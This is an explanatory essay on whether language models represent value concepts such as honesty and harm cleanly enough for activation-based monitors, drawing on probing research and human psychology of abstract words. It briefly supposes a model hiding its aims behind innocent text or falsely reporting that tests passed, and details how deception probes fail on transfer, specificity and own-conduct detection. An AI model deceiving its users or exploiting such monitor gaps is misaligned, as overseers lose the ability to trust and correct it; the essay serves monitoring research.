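# Are abstract value concepts represented cleanly enough to monitor inside language models?

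## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, computes long lists of numbers for every word it reads or writes. Developers can inspect those numbers while the model runs. A representation-based monitor is a detector that reads them instead of the model's written output and raises a flag when a chosen concept appears to be active. Interest in such monitors comes largely from safety research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives one reason for looking inside a model, which is that a capable model may learn to produce innocent-sounding text while it pursues something else. A monitor that reads only the text could then miss it.

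Many of the concepts that matter for monitoring are value concepts, which are abstract concepts people use to judge conduct, such as honesty, harm, fairness and obligation. Unlike the concept of a table, they don't refer to physical objects. If language models represent value concepts more weakly or more diffusely than tangible things, simple monitors for value concepts will work less well, and possibly not well enough to rely on.

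### A dog monitor and a dishonesty monitor

Suppose an engineer has to build two monitors for the same model. The first should flag any text that mentions dogs. The engineer collects a few thousand sentences, half of them about dogs, and trains a detector to tell the halves apart. Any reader can check the labels. A few cases are awkward, such as "hot dogs" or "a dogged defence", but they are easy to settle.

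The other monitor should flag dishonesty by the model, and the first difficulty is labeling examples of it correctly. A false answer may be an honest mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so a correct label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays in the garden. The owner has acquired a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may not be deceiving her strategically. Role-play also makes labeling harder, since a model that plays a deceitful character on request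 may just be following instructions. And a prompt can change what a model takes to be true, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is sincere.

Even with perfect labels, a detector can only generalise if something inside the model is reliably present whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether any such common element exists. They give the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks (moves that unmask an attack by another piece). An opponent can easily see the pattern, but the program need not contain a component for discovered attacks, because each one may result from its search for good moves. Dishonesty could be a similar pattern. So when a dishonesty detector scores badly, the cause may be a diffuse representation or poor labels, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

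### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on this model, reading the last token of each text. The detectors did little better than guessing before the first layer, where the activation reflects only that one token. They did far better at every later layer, once the model had mixed in the context.

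We can picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. Researchers think a concept's presence varies along a line in that space, called a direction. If a dog direction exists, the activations for "the puppy barked" lie further along it than those for "the kettle boiled".

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers and decides from the total whether the concept is present:

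score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activation's numbers, the w's are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and b is a constant. For a toy activation (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), weights (2, −1, 0) and a constant of −1, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3. This is above zero, so the probe classifies the concept as present. What the probe learns depends heavily on the choice of examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues took sentences from old books as templates and had another model write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, a character in the first sentence announces the aim of reaching a million followers, and a character in the second says that the followers need to see something. The two sentences have a similar structure, so the probe is less likely to succeed by detecting length or style.

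Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier. A difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. If activations average (0.9, 0.2) on dog texts and (0.1, 0.2) on other texts, the vector is (0.8, 0). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic used a similar method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They averaged the activations of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 over stories in which a character feels a given emotion, then subtracted the average across all 171 emotions on their list.

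Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to dogs, another to legal contracts. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that researchers can't specify beforehand which concepts the features will represent, and that training takes more than a billion examples, compared with roughly 8,000 to 15,000 for each of their own concepts.

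None of these tools shows that the model uses the direction they find. *Don't Ask* (2026) explains that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects in the activations. Researchers therefore use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector at the words describing an activity lowered its score by 303 points on average, and adding the "blissful" vector raised scores by 212.

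Several numbers describe how well a detector performs. AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two dog sentences score 0.9 and 0.6, and three other sentences score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the dog sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false alarms. Separation, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of positive and negative cases, measured in standard deviations. If the positives average 3 and the negatives 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, d′ is 2.

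### How abstract are value concepts?

A concept is concrete if people can perceive its instances with their senses, and abstract if they cannot. The distinction is a matter of degree. Strik Lievers, Bolognesi and Winter note that most people would judge hope and hatred to be more abstract than carrots, dogs and hammers. Psychologists measure these judgements with concreteness ratings, which are the average scores people give a word for how far it refers to something perceptible.

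The largest set of concreteness ratings in common use comes from Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. More than 4,000 people recruited online rated words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with about 25 raters for each word. The instructions explained that one can point to a couch, or jump to show what jumping is, whereas justice needs other words to explain it. "Equality" scored 1.41. A public copy of the list, *concreteness ratings*, gives "canine" as 4.71 and "untruthfulness" as 1.73.

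Value concepts, or at least their instances, fall at different points on this scale. Many instances of harm are visible, such as a burn or a broken arm, and the related word "bloodstained" has a high score of 4.37. Other harms, such as a ruined reputation, can't be seen. Honesty is harder to perceive. People can hear a lie, but they can't hear the mismatch between the speaker's words and beliefs that makes it a lie. Obligation has almost no perceptible instances. People can see a signed contract but not the duty it creates, and the related word "accountability" scores 1.55. If abstractness itself weakened a model's representation of a concept, detectors for obligation should do worse than detectors for harm, other things being equal.

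The ratings deserve some caution. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023) point out in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* that people agree about the extremes and disagree about the middle. Pollock (2017) argues in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* that for nearly every word in the middle of the scale, the average does not reflect the judgements people made. For example, an average of 3 can hide a split between raters who chose 1 and raters who chose 5. Raters also judge words in isolation, so a single score may mix several senses. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues examine this problem through metaphor in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings*.

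Brysbaert and colleagues asked people to consider all the senses as well as their own actions, but the scores mostly followed sight and touch. "Noisy" scored 1.69. "Loving" scored 1.73, the same as "untruthfulness", while "sailing" scored 4.17, although far more people have loved than have sailed. A low rating is therefore good evidence that a thing is hard to see or touch, but much weaker evidence that people know it only through language. Theories of how people learn abstract words depend partly on that difference.

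### What "clean enough" means

A concept can be easy to detect in one respect and very hard to detect in another, so it helps to split the question into four tests: strength, concentration, specificity and transfer.

Strength is how well the detector's scores separate cases with the concept from cases without it. AUROC and d′ measure strength directly, and it is the figure papers report most readily.

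Concentration describes whether a concept is represented along one direction or many. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* treats the variety of deception as a basic obstacle to any universal probe, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites recent findings that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. Concentration is harder to measure than strength. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed their activations and found that probes with fewer than 80 weights, instead of 4,096, kept good accuracy. This helps check that the probe is not doing the learning itself, but it does not show how many directions a concept has, because a linear probe reads a single direction however many weights it has. Training separate probes on different kinds of case and comparing the results is more informative. The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) suits this method because it labels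 falsification, concealment and equivocation separately. A monitor can still work when a concept has many directions, but they make monitoring harder by an amount that depends on the signal and noise.

A specific monitor gives low scores to cases that resemble the concept but aren't instances of it. These include wolves and cats for the dog monitor, and fiction, jokes, honest errors and essays about lying for the dishonesty monitor. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that an earlier deception probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. A high AUROC can hide this problem because it depends on which negative cases the researchers chose. For example, a deception probe could score well if its only honest examples were recipes and weather reports, and still fire on fiction or jokes.

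Transfer is how well a probe trained on one kind of text works on another. A probe can do well on text like its training data and still transfer poorly. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid it. The probe was right about hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Lie detectors have a milder version of this problem. In the earlier benchmarks that *AgentDecept* reviews, their performance varies with the setting and the type of lie.

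### Mention, application and own conduct

Even a detector that passes all four tests may be detecting the wrong thing, because a concept such as dishonesty can be involved in a conversation in different ways. The text may mention the concept, as when a user asks where the word "lie" comes from. The model may apply the concept to a situation, as when a user describes a colleague who hid losses from the auditors, perhaps without using any word for dishonesty. Or the concept may describe the model's own conduct, as when the model lies to a user by saying that software passed its tests when it failed.

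Automatic moderation has long confused mention with use. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that many errors came from classifiers mistaking posts that quoted harmful language in order to oppose it for posts that were themselves harmful. Inside a model, the layer matters. In Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found that "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar scores at the emotion word in early layers, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped almost to zero. They also varied only the dose in a cheerful message from a user who had taken Tylenol and felt great. At 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the score for the "terrified" vector rose in the late layers, though nothing in the message expressed fear. Early layers seem to mostly track the words and later layers the situation, so a probe on an early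 layer is likely to detect mentions.

A monitor usually needs to detect own conduct, though application is enough for a filter that screens users' requests for harmful content. Own conduct is also the hardest of the three to isolate. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for those of the other party. Neither set was specific to the AI assistant, since the same directions also represented the emotions of the human user and of generic characters called Person 1 and Person 2. Emotions are not value concepts, and honesty may work differently. If it works the same way, a probe could at best detect that the current speaker is being dishonest, and the monitor would need some other way to tell whether the model is speaking in its own voice or writing dialogue for a fictional character.

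The same gap matters when interpreting probes trained on sentences about other people. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran their ambition probe word by word through short stories in which ambition appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. In the example they show, the score rises when new words imply ambition and falls as the story moves on. They reasonably describe this as tracking what the model is "thinking" about. The probe takes little compute and gives a readable signal that a character in the story is ambitious, but it gives no evidence about whether the model itself is ambitious.

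## How people learn and represent abstract words

People learn most concrete words before most abstract ones, and adults usually find concrete words easier to recognise and remember. One explanation is that people learn concrete words partly through their senses and can't do the same for abstract words. If that is right, a system that learns only from text might have trouble with concepts such as honesty or fairness. But psychologists have proposed several other explanations, and some give no reason to expect trouble.

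### When abstract words enter a child's vocabulary

By six months, infants understand some words for objects, such as "apple" and "shoe". Bergelson and Swingley (2013), in *The acquisition of abstract words by young infants*, tested when they begin to understand other kinds of words. Each of 98 infants, aged 6 to 16 months, watched two videos side by side while a parent named the event in one of them. An infant who knows the word should look more at the matching video. On average, the infants did so by 10 months, and the effect became much stronger at around 14 months.

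The words included "eat" and "all gone", which are abstract only in a loose sense. Anyone can see a person eat, and the video for "all gone" showed someone peering into an empty bowl. So a lack of anything to perceive can't explain the delay. Bergelson and Swingley found a possible explanation in recordings of mothers with their infants. The mothers said abstract words during the matching event less often than they said concrete words with the matching object present. An infant who hears "eat" between meals sees little that would connect the word to its meaning. *Bergelson & Swingley (2013)*, a 2013 commentary on the blog Babies Learning Language, notes that the experiment always paired "all gone" with "hi", so the infants may have known only "hi". The oldest age group also had just 18 infants.

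In their second year, children begin to talk about things that are not in front of them. Bellagamba, Borghi and colleagues filmed eight American children playing with their mothers every two weeks from 12 to 24 months (*Abstractness emerges progressively over the second year of life*, 2022). The children's use of abstract words grew slowly throughout, with the largest increases between 12 and 15 months and between 22 and 24 months.

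Children learn most abstract words after the age of four. In *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence*, Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco combined Brysbaert and colleagues' concreteness ratings for 13,266 English words with adults' estimates of the age at which they learned each word. They counted every word rated below 3 on the five-point concreteness scale as abstract, and estimated that abstract words make up less than 10% of children's vocabulary before the age of four and more than 40% by 12. The share grows fastest at about eight and a half.

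Adults can barely remember when they learned a word, but their estimates correlate with how often it appears in the subtitles of BBC children's programmes. The estimated ages are therefore a fair guide to when children encounter words, but a less reliable one to when they understand them. The cut-off at 3 is weaker because it falls in the part of the scale where raters disagree most.

### What helps children learn abstract words

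The obvious explanation is that people learn abstract words through language. Nobody can point to an idea, but a child who already knows many words can work out what "idea" means from the sentences around it. Grammar offers some clues. Verbs for mental states often come with a phrase that gives their object, as in "I worry about", so a child who hears an unknown verb used this way can guess that it describes a state of mind. Children could also learn which words tend to occur together, without using grammar. Ponari and colleagues call both versions the "Abstract-via-Language" hypothesis. Language models also learn roughly from co-occurrence.

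If people learn abstract words mainly through language, those with poor language should have particular trouble with them. The evidence conflicts. Lorusso, Burigo and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Using Abstract Words*, compared stories told by people with Down syndrome, which mainly affects language, and by people with Williams syndrome, whose difficulties are mainly visual and spatial. The Down syndrome group used a larger share of concrete words than both the Williams syndrome group and typically developing people, as the language account predicts.

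Ponari's group found a different result in children with developmental language disorder, who have lasting problems with language. Their paper *Learning Abstract Words and Concepts* (2018) describes the theory in question, that children learn abstract words mainly from statistical patterns in the language they hear. A summary of the project, the University of Kent's *Learning abstract concepts*, reports that these children recognised words less accurately than their peers and gave poorer definitions, but that their deficit was no greater for abstract words than for concrete ones. The two studies used different tasks, choosing words for a story in one and recognising or defining words in the other, and Down syndrome affects much more than language. Still, the Kent result is some evidence against the view that abstract words depend on language and concrete words don't.

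Kousta and colleagues proposed in 2011 that abstract words draw on feelings the way concrete words draw on sights and sounds. For example, a child might learn "unfair" partly by connecting the word with the anger of getting the smaller slice. If so, the abstract words children learn first should be emotional ones. Ponari and colleagues tested this with ratings of valence, which is how positive or negative a word feels. Adults reported learning both positive and negative abstract words earlier than neutral ones. For concrete words, they reported learning positive ones first, then neutral ones, then negative ones. In a collection of speech to children, more than 70% of the abstract words had an emotional tone, compared with 52% of the concrete words.

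Ponari and colleagues also tested 60 children aged 6 to 11. The children heard 24 abstract words, 24 concrete words of similar length and frequency, and 48 made-up words, and judged whether each was real. Concreteness had no significant overall effect on accuracy. Emotional tone helped only with abstract words and only at ages eight and nine, when children recognised positive words, but not negative ones, better than neutral ones. The youngest children knew too few of the words for a fair test, and older children had caught up on the neutral words by age ten. The group aged eight and nine had just 16 children after exclusions, so this is only suggestive support for the emotional account.

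Other people probably also help us learn abstract words. Borghi, Mazzuca and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Words as Social Tools*, discuss a theory called Words As social Tools, which holds that abstract words draw on language, social interaction and inner experience, including sensing one's own body and being aware of one's own thinking. A child can check the meaning of "dog" by looking at a dog, but has to rely on other people to settle whether taking the last biscuit was unfair. Borghi (2020), in *A Future of Words*, adds that the mixture varies between kinds of abstract concept, such as numbers, emotions and social concepts. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any result fits some mixture.

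The field has moved towards this mixed view. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary that a large group of researchers wrote and voted on, gives a lack of sensory content as the "historical" definition of abstractness. Its contemporary definition is that people understand abstract concepts primarily through language, but also through emotion, introspection and awareness of their own thinking. Ninety-five percent of the group endorsed the entry.

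### Learning about lies and obligations

A child who learns the word "lie" has to learn a judgement along with the meaning, and the two seem to develop together. Children between two and five accept true statements and reject false ones. As they get better at labelling these "truth" and "lie", they also come to approve of truths and disapprove of lies. But at this age they show little awareness that what the speaker knew separates a lie from a mistake, so their early concept of a lie is closer to "a bad, false thing to say".

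The adult concept of a lie, which depends partly on what the speaker believes, takes years to form. *Lies and Truth* (Strichartz and Burton, 1990) examined how 150 people in five groups, from nursery school to adulthood, used "lie" and "truth". The results support the view that people gradually develop prototypes, which are typical cases they compare other cases with.

English uses the same verbs for obligations, as in "you must share," and for conclusions, as in "it must be raining." Children generally use these verbs for obligations first. An obligation is invisible, but a child can often see what happens when somebody ignores one, such as an adult frowning or taking a toy away. The child can therefore learn a good deal about "must" from who says it and what follows. Text also contains many rules and accounts of people breaking them, although a reader gets only the description. A detector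 trained on sentences containing "must" could easily mix obligations with conclusions.

### Why adults find concrete words easier

Adults process a concrete word like "table" faster and more accurately than an abstract word like "honesty" (examples from *Concreteness Effects of Constituents in Naming Mandarin Compounds*). They also remember concrete words better and define them more fully. Psychologists call this advantage the concreteness effect. Connell and Lynott (2012) cite exceptions: an experiment with Chinese characters that found no difference in speed or accuracy, and studies of patients with certain memory disorders who do better with abstract words.

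The best-known explanation is dual coding, which Allan Paivio developed from the 1970s onwards. He proposed that people store a concrete word both as language and as a mental image, but an abstract word only as language. The image would give them a second way to reach the concrete word's meaning. If Paivio is right, the advantage of concrete words should depend on how easily people can picture what a word refers to, which psychologists call imageability.

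Paula Schwanenflugel's context availability hypothesis explains the difference through verbal memory, without images. A concrete word has strong links to a few contexts, while an abstract word has weak links to many. "Table" brings a kitchen or a dining room to mind. "Obligation" could concern a debt, a parent, a treaty or a dinner invitation, and none of these comes to mind immediately. If this is right, giving readers a context should close the gap. Schwanenflugel and Edward Shoben reported in 1983 that people read abstract sentences more slowly than concrete ones in isolation, but about as fast after a paragraph of context. Dual coding doesn't predict that, since the added context doesn't make an abstract sentence much easier to picture.

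Hoffman and colleagues measure how varied a word's contexts are with a score called semantic diversity. They take the passages in a large body of text that contain the word, represent each passage as a list of numbers, and calculate the average similarity between the passages. The lower the average, the higher the word's semantic diversity. A word with high diversity means somewhat different things in different contexts, so it takes effort for a person to select the meaning that fits.

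Hoffman's review, *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words*, reports that the vast majority of people with language impairments have more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones. The review attributes this partly to poorer representations and partly to the extra work of choosing a meaning in context. These problems differ because a poor representation contains little information to find, while a variable one may contain plenty that comes out differently each time.

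People also seem to organise concrete and abstract words differently. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* describes research in which concrete concepts group mainly by similarity (as with an onion and a carrot) and abstract concepts mainly by association (as with an onion and a knife). Abstract words have more associations than concrete words, but the associations are weaker.

Kousta and colleagues argue that feelings support abstract words, and that abstract words carry more feeling on average than concrete ones. If so, abstract words should have an advantage once everything that favours concrete words is controlled for. They tested this with lexical decision, a task in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They held constant how familiar the words were, how early people learn them, how easy they are to picture and how easily a context comes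 to mind. People responded faster to the abstract words, and emotional tone accounted for the difference. Dual coding and context availability can explain why the advantage for concrete words might disappear under these conditions, but not why it reversed.

Most abstract words are hard to picture, however, so a researcher who matches them with concrete words on imageability ends up with unusual examples of one kind or the other. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that emotion helps people recognise words, but weaker evidence about how they represent a typical abstract concept.

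Pollock found that emotion can also hide the concreteness effect. He ran three memory experiments with words from the two ends of the concreteness scale. In the first, 50 people heard lists of eight words and recalled 58% of the concrete words and 56% of the abstract ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the second, people recalled slightly more abstract words than concrete ones, but they recalled so few of either that the result means little. Pollock then noticed that his abstract words were more emotional. When he matched the lists for emotional tone and tested 62 people, they recalled 68% of the concrete words and 62% of the abstract ones, a statistically significant difference. So concreteness makes words easier to remember even when emotional tone is matched. Pollock did not match the words on imageability or variety of contexts, so his experiments can't show whether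 images or contexts are responsible.

In twelve published experiments that Pollock reviewed, the supposedly abstract words had average concreteness ratings between about 2.2 and 3.5, with so much disagreement that some raters must have called them concrete. Researchers had often compared words that everyone found concrete with words that raters disagreed about. Among the nouns in the Brysbaert list that all raters knew, Pollock counted 2,888 that people agree are concrete and only 275 that people agree are abstract. Anyone who uses the same ratings to compare concepts inside a language model will face the same shortage of clearly abstract nouns.

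Of these proposals, variety of context and emotional tone seem to bear most directly on value concepts. *Effects of Emotional Experience in Lexical Decision* describes how "justice", which has both, comes up in courtrooms, playgrounds and family rooms, where it may go with joy, dismay, anger or frustration. By contrast, the word "moment" doesn't readily bring any feeling to mind. The two words would look much the same if they were rated only on concreteness.

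### How far people agree about abstract words

If people mean different things by "fairness", a model that learns from their writing has no single concept to learn. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults understood 90 words, using their ratings of how the words relate to one another and the patterns of brain activity each word produced. On both measures, people differed more as the words became more abstract. Similarly, *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* reports that in a simpler task, listing a concept's properties, people agree more about a dog or a pizza than about intelligence or justice.

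A more recent and much larger set of brain scans suggests the opposite. In *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) scanned 44, 44 and 23 people in three experiments while they rated how familiar they were with nouns, 806 in all. In every experiment, the pattern of brain activity for a noun was more similar across people when the noun was abstract. In one network of brain regions, the correlation between concreteness and this similarity was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the three experiments. Differences in word frequency, length and age of learning didn't explain the result.

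The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Mazurchuk and colleagues found that abstract nouns tend to engage brain regions involved in social and emotional processing. If most abstract nouns engage these regions in most people, agreement will be high for each noun, even if the scans barely distinguish "fairness" from "loyalty". Wang and Bi's ratings test whether people place the same words near each other, which is closer to meaning. But Wang and Bi also found more disagreement in brain activity, so the difference in measures can't fully explain the conflict. Mazurchuk and colleagues' newer study has the stronger data on brain activity, with over 800 nouns and three groups of people, but Wang and Bi's ratings are still the better evidence on whether people mean the same thing by a word.

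People also differ in what they mean by words when they write, which matters more for a system that learns from text. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings* analyzed text from 500 Reddit users, each of whom had written between 3.8 and 32.3 million words. It inferred what each person meant by a word from the words around it. Meanings differed significantly between people, and concreteness, semantic diversity and social factors each explained part of the variation.

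Disagreement about a value word isn't necessarily random. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay showed this for the word "lie" in 1981. They proposed that in a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these elements being present or absent, and asked people to what extent the character had lied. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, used adapted versions of all eight. Six of them are roughly as follows.

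| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who ate a cake denies eating it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pupil says she is ill to avoid a test, then finds that she really is | No | Yes | Yes |
| A guest politely praises a dismal dinner, expecting nobody to believe it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A boy on his way to play video games tells his mother only that he will pass a shop, unaware that it has moved | Yes | No | Yes |
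| A woman asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend says, truthfully, that he has been ill | No | No | Yes |
| A nurse confuses two patients' operations | Yes | No | No |

The scores formed a scale. In a summary quoted in hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), Coleman and Kay report that the story with all three elements scored by far the highest and the story with none scored by far the lowest. They compared 19 pairs of stories in which one story had all the elements of the other plus at least one more. In every pair, most people gave the higher score to the story with more elements, and 18 of the 19 results were significant at the 1% level. The speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then the actual falsity of the statement.

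The order of importance varies between languages. Adha gave the stories to 120 Indonesian speakers and analysed the answers of the 102 who got the two obvious cases right. For them, whether the statement was false mattered more than whether the speaker believed it. Earlier replications with Arabic and Spanish speakers had found that belief mattered most, as in English. The ranking isn't settled for English either. Adha notes that John and Angelo Turri concluded that a lie, in the ordinary sense, has to be false, which would mean that the pupil who turned out to be ill only thought she was lying.

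So people agree on clear cases of "lie" but disagree about borderline ones, and the elements of a clear case can occur separately. A yes-or-no label doesn't record which elements are present or how clear the case is, which is a problem for anyone who trains an honesty probe on such labels. The stories can also help check what a probe has learned. A probe that responds to falsity should react to the confused nurse, and one that responds to deceptive intent should react to the woman who mentions her ex-boyfriend's illness.

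### Moral judgment in the brain

Brain imaging can test whether moral concepts share a representation or have separate ones. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, tested this for Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people judge conduct through distinct sets of intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A rival view holds that all moral judgments are ultimately based on a concern about harm.

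Sixty-four people rated how wrong various actions were while an fMRI scanner tracked their brain activity through changes in blood flow. Some actions, such as cheating on a test, violated one of the moral foundations. Others only broke a convention. Examples of these in UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* and Dolan's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023) include drinking coffee with a spoon and eating cereal with water instead of milk. The conventional cases let the researchers separate moral wrongness from oddness.

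All the moral violations activated a common network, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. This network overlapped heavily with the regions people use to work out what others are thinking. But the finer patterns of activity within it differed between foundations, and a classifier that Hopp and colleagues trained on these patterns could identify which foundation a person was judging. Hopp compares this to the part of the brain that responds to pictures of both houses and faces, where the detailed pattern of activity shows which one the person is looking at.

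The classifier works on the same principle as a probe on a language model and has a similar weakness. Stories about cheating and physical cruelty differ in subject matter as well as moral category, and the classifier may have used both. The participants were also mostly young adults from one university community, and the patterns differed between liberals and conservatives. But the common network is harder to attribute to subject matter, because it appeared across all the foundations. The most reasonable interpretation is that moral judgments share something general but also have more specific patterns for different kinds of wrong.

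### What the human evidence predicts for a system that learns from text

None of these studies tested language models, so predictions about models are loose inferences from human data. A model trains on far more text than any person reads, and it doesn't develop through childhood as people do. Many current models also train on images, so a theory about learning from text alone only partly applies to them. With those reservations, the evidence supports at least three different expectations about models.

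According to Paivio's dual coding theory, concrete words have an advantage because people store an image as well as a verbal form. A system that learns only from text has no image for any word, even "table", so the theory gives a reason to expect a smaller gap between concrete and abstract words in such a system than in people, or no gap. The simple argument that such a system should represent abstract concepts less well because they have no sensory anchor therefore doesn't work.

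A better argument for a deficit is that the people who wrote the text do not all agree on what is fair, so their writing about fairness may be less consistent than their writing about tables. They have all seen tables, and they mention legs, plates and kitchens in fairly consistent ways. Wang and Bi's results support this argument, and those of Mazurchuk and colleagues count somewhat against it. If it is right, probes for value concepts should separate cases poorly even on text similar to the probes' training data.

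It is also possible that there is no deficit. If people learn abstract words largely through language, then text supplies most of what a learner needs. Models might even learn concrete concepts less well than abstract ones, since writers leave out much of what everyone can see. The main doubt concerns emotion and social life. Text is full of quarrels, apologies and hurt feelings, and a model can learn which words go with them, but Kousta and colleagues think children learn from the feelings themselves. The Kent finding is another reason for caution. Children with a language disorder showed no special trouble with abstract words, though they should have if language were especially important for learning them.

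The remaining possibility is that a model represents abstract concepts well, but along directions that vary with context. The work on context availability and semantic diversity leads most naturally to this possibility. For example, a model might represent unfairness clearly in both a story about a playground and an argument about tax, but use a different direction in each. The brain imaging suggests a milder version for morality in general, with one shared component and several specific ones. Coleman and Kay's stories suggest that falsity, belief and intent could vary separately even within the concept of a lie.

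A deficit and a dependence on context would look different in an experiment. If there were a deficit, a probe for fairness would score poorly whatever text researchers trained it on. If the direction varies with context, a probe trained on playground stories would score well on other playground stories but worse on arguments about tax. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to run both tests on concrete concepts too, using words of similar frequency and emotional tone. They would also have to vary the contexts as widely for "dog" as for "fairness", because a dog probe trained only on stories about pets may fail on a veterinary textbook.

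## What spreading a concept out does to a detector

If a model represents a value concept diffusely, a linear probe used as a monitor can work just as well or miss most of the cases it should catch, depending on how the concept is spread out.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a spiral. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 2 represents the positions of stars on a sphere. These shapes also affect what models do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture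 Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that moving activations along a curve like the circle or spiral steers the model smoothly from one value to the next.

A curved concept mainly causes trouble for a detector when the label covers scattered parts of the curve. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that a single value such as Monday is still linearly separable. Within the plane of the circle, a straight line can separate Monday from the other days, or the weekend from the working week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

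Lee and colleagues list no value concepts among their exceptions to linear representation, and their examples of it include truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. But they point out that nobody can refute the weak claim that some concepts are represented linearly, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They argue that a claim of linearity only makes sense for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. The result can depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling "my" discs from "your" discs. A probe for fairness could likewise score poorly because the model's distinction between fair and unfair differs from that of the people who labelled the examples.

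*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why training might produce directions. If hidden concepts generate text, then under certain conditions a model that learns to predict the next word will have activations that are approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of those concepts, given the text so far. If this is right, a borderline lie should fall partway along the direction for lying. However, proofs of this kind apply to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

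### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and a model that can discuss almost anything probably needs more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks fit in extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Toy Models* studied small artificial networks and warns that the geometry it found may not carry over to real ones.

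Superposition causes interference, which means a probe for one concept can also pick up others. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads along the cat direction gives a happy text with no cat in it a score of 0.6. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same two concepts to show how a better probe avoids the problem. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still gives a cat text a score of 1, but it gives the happy text 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. It works because its weights are at right angles to the happy direction, even though the cat direction is not.

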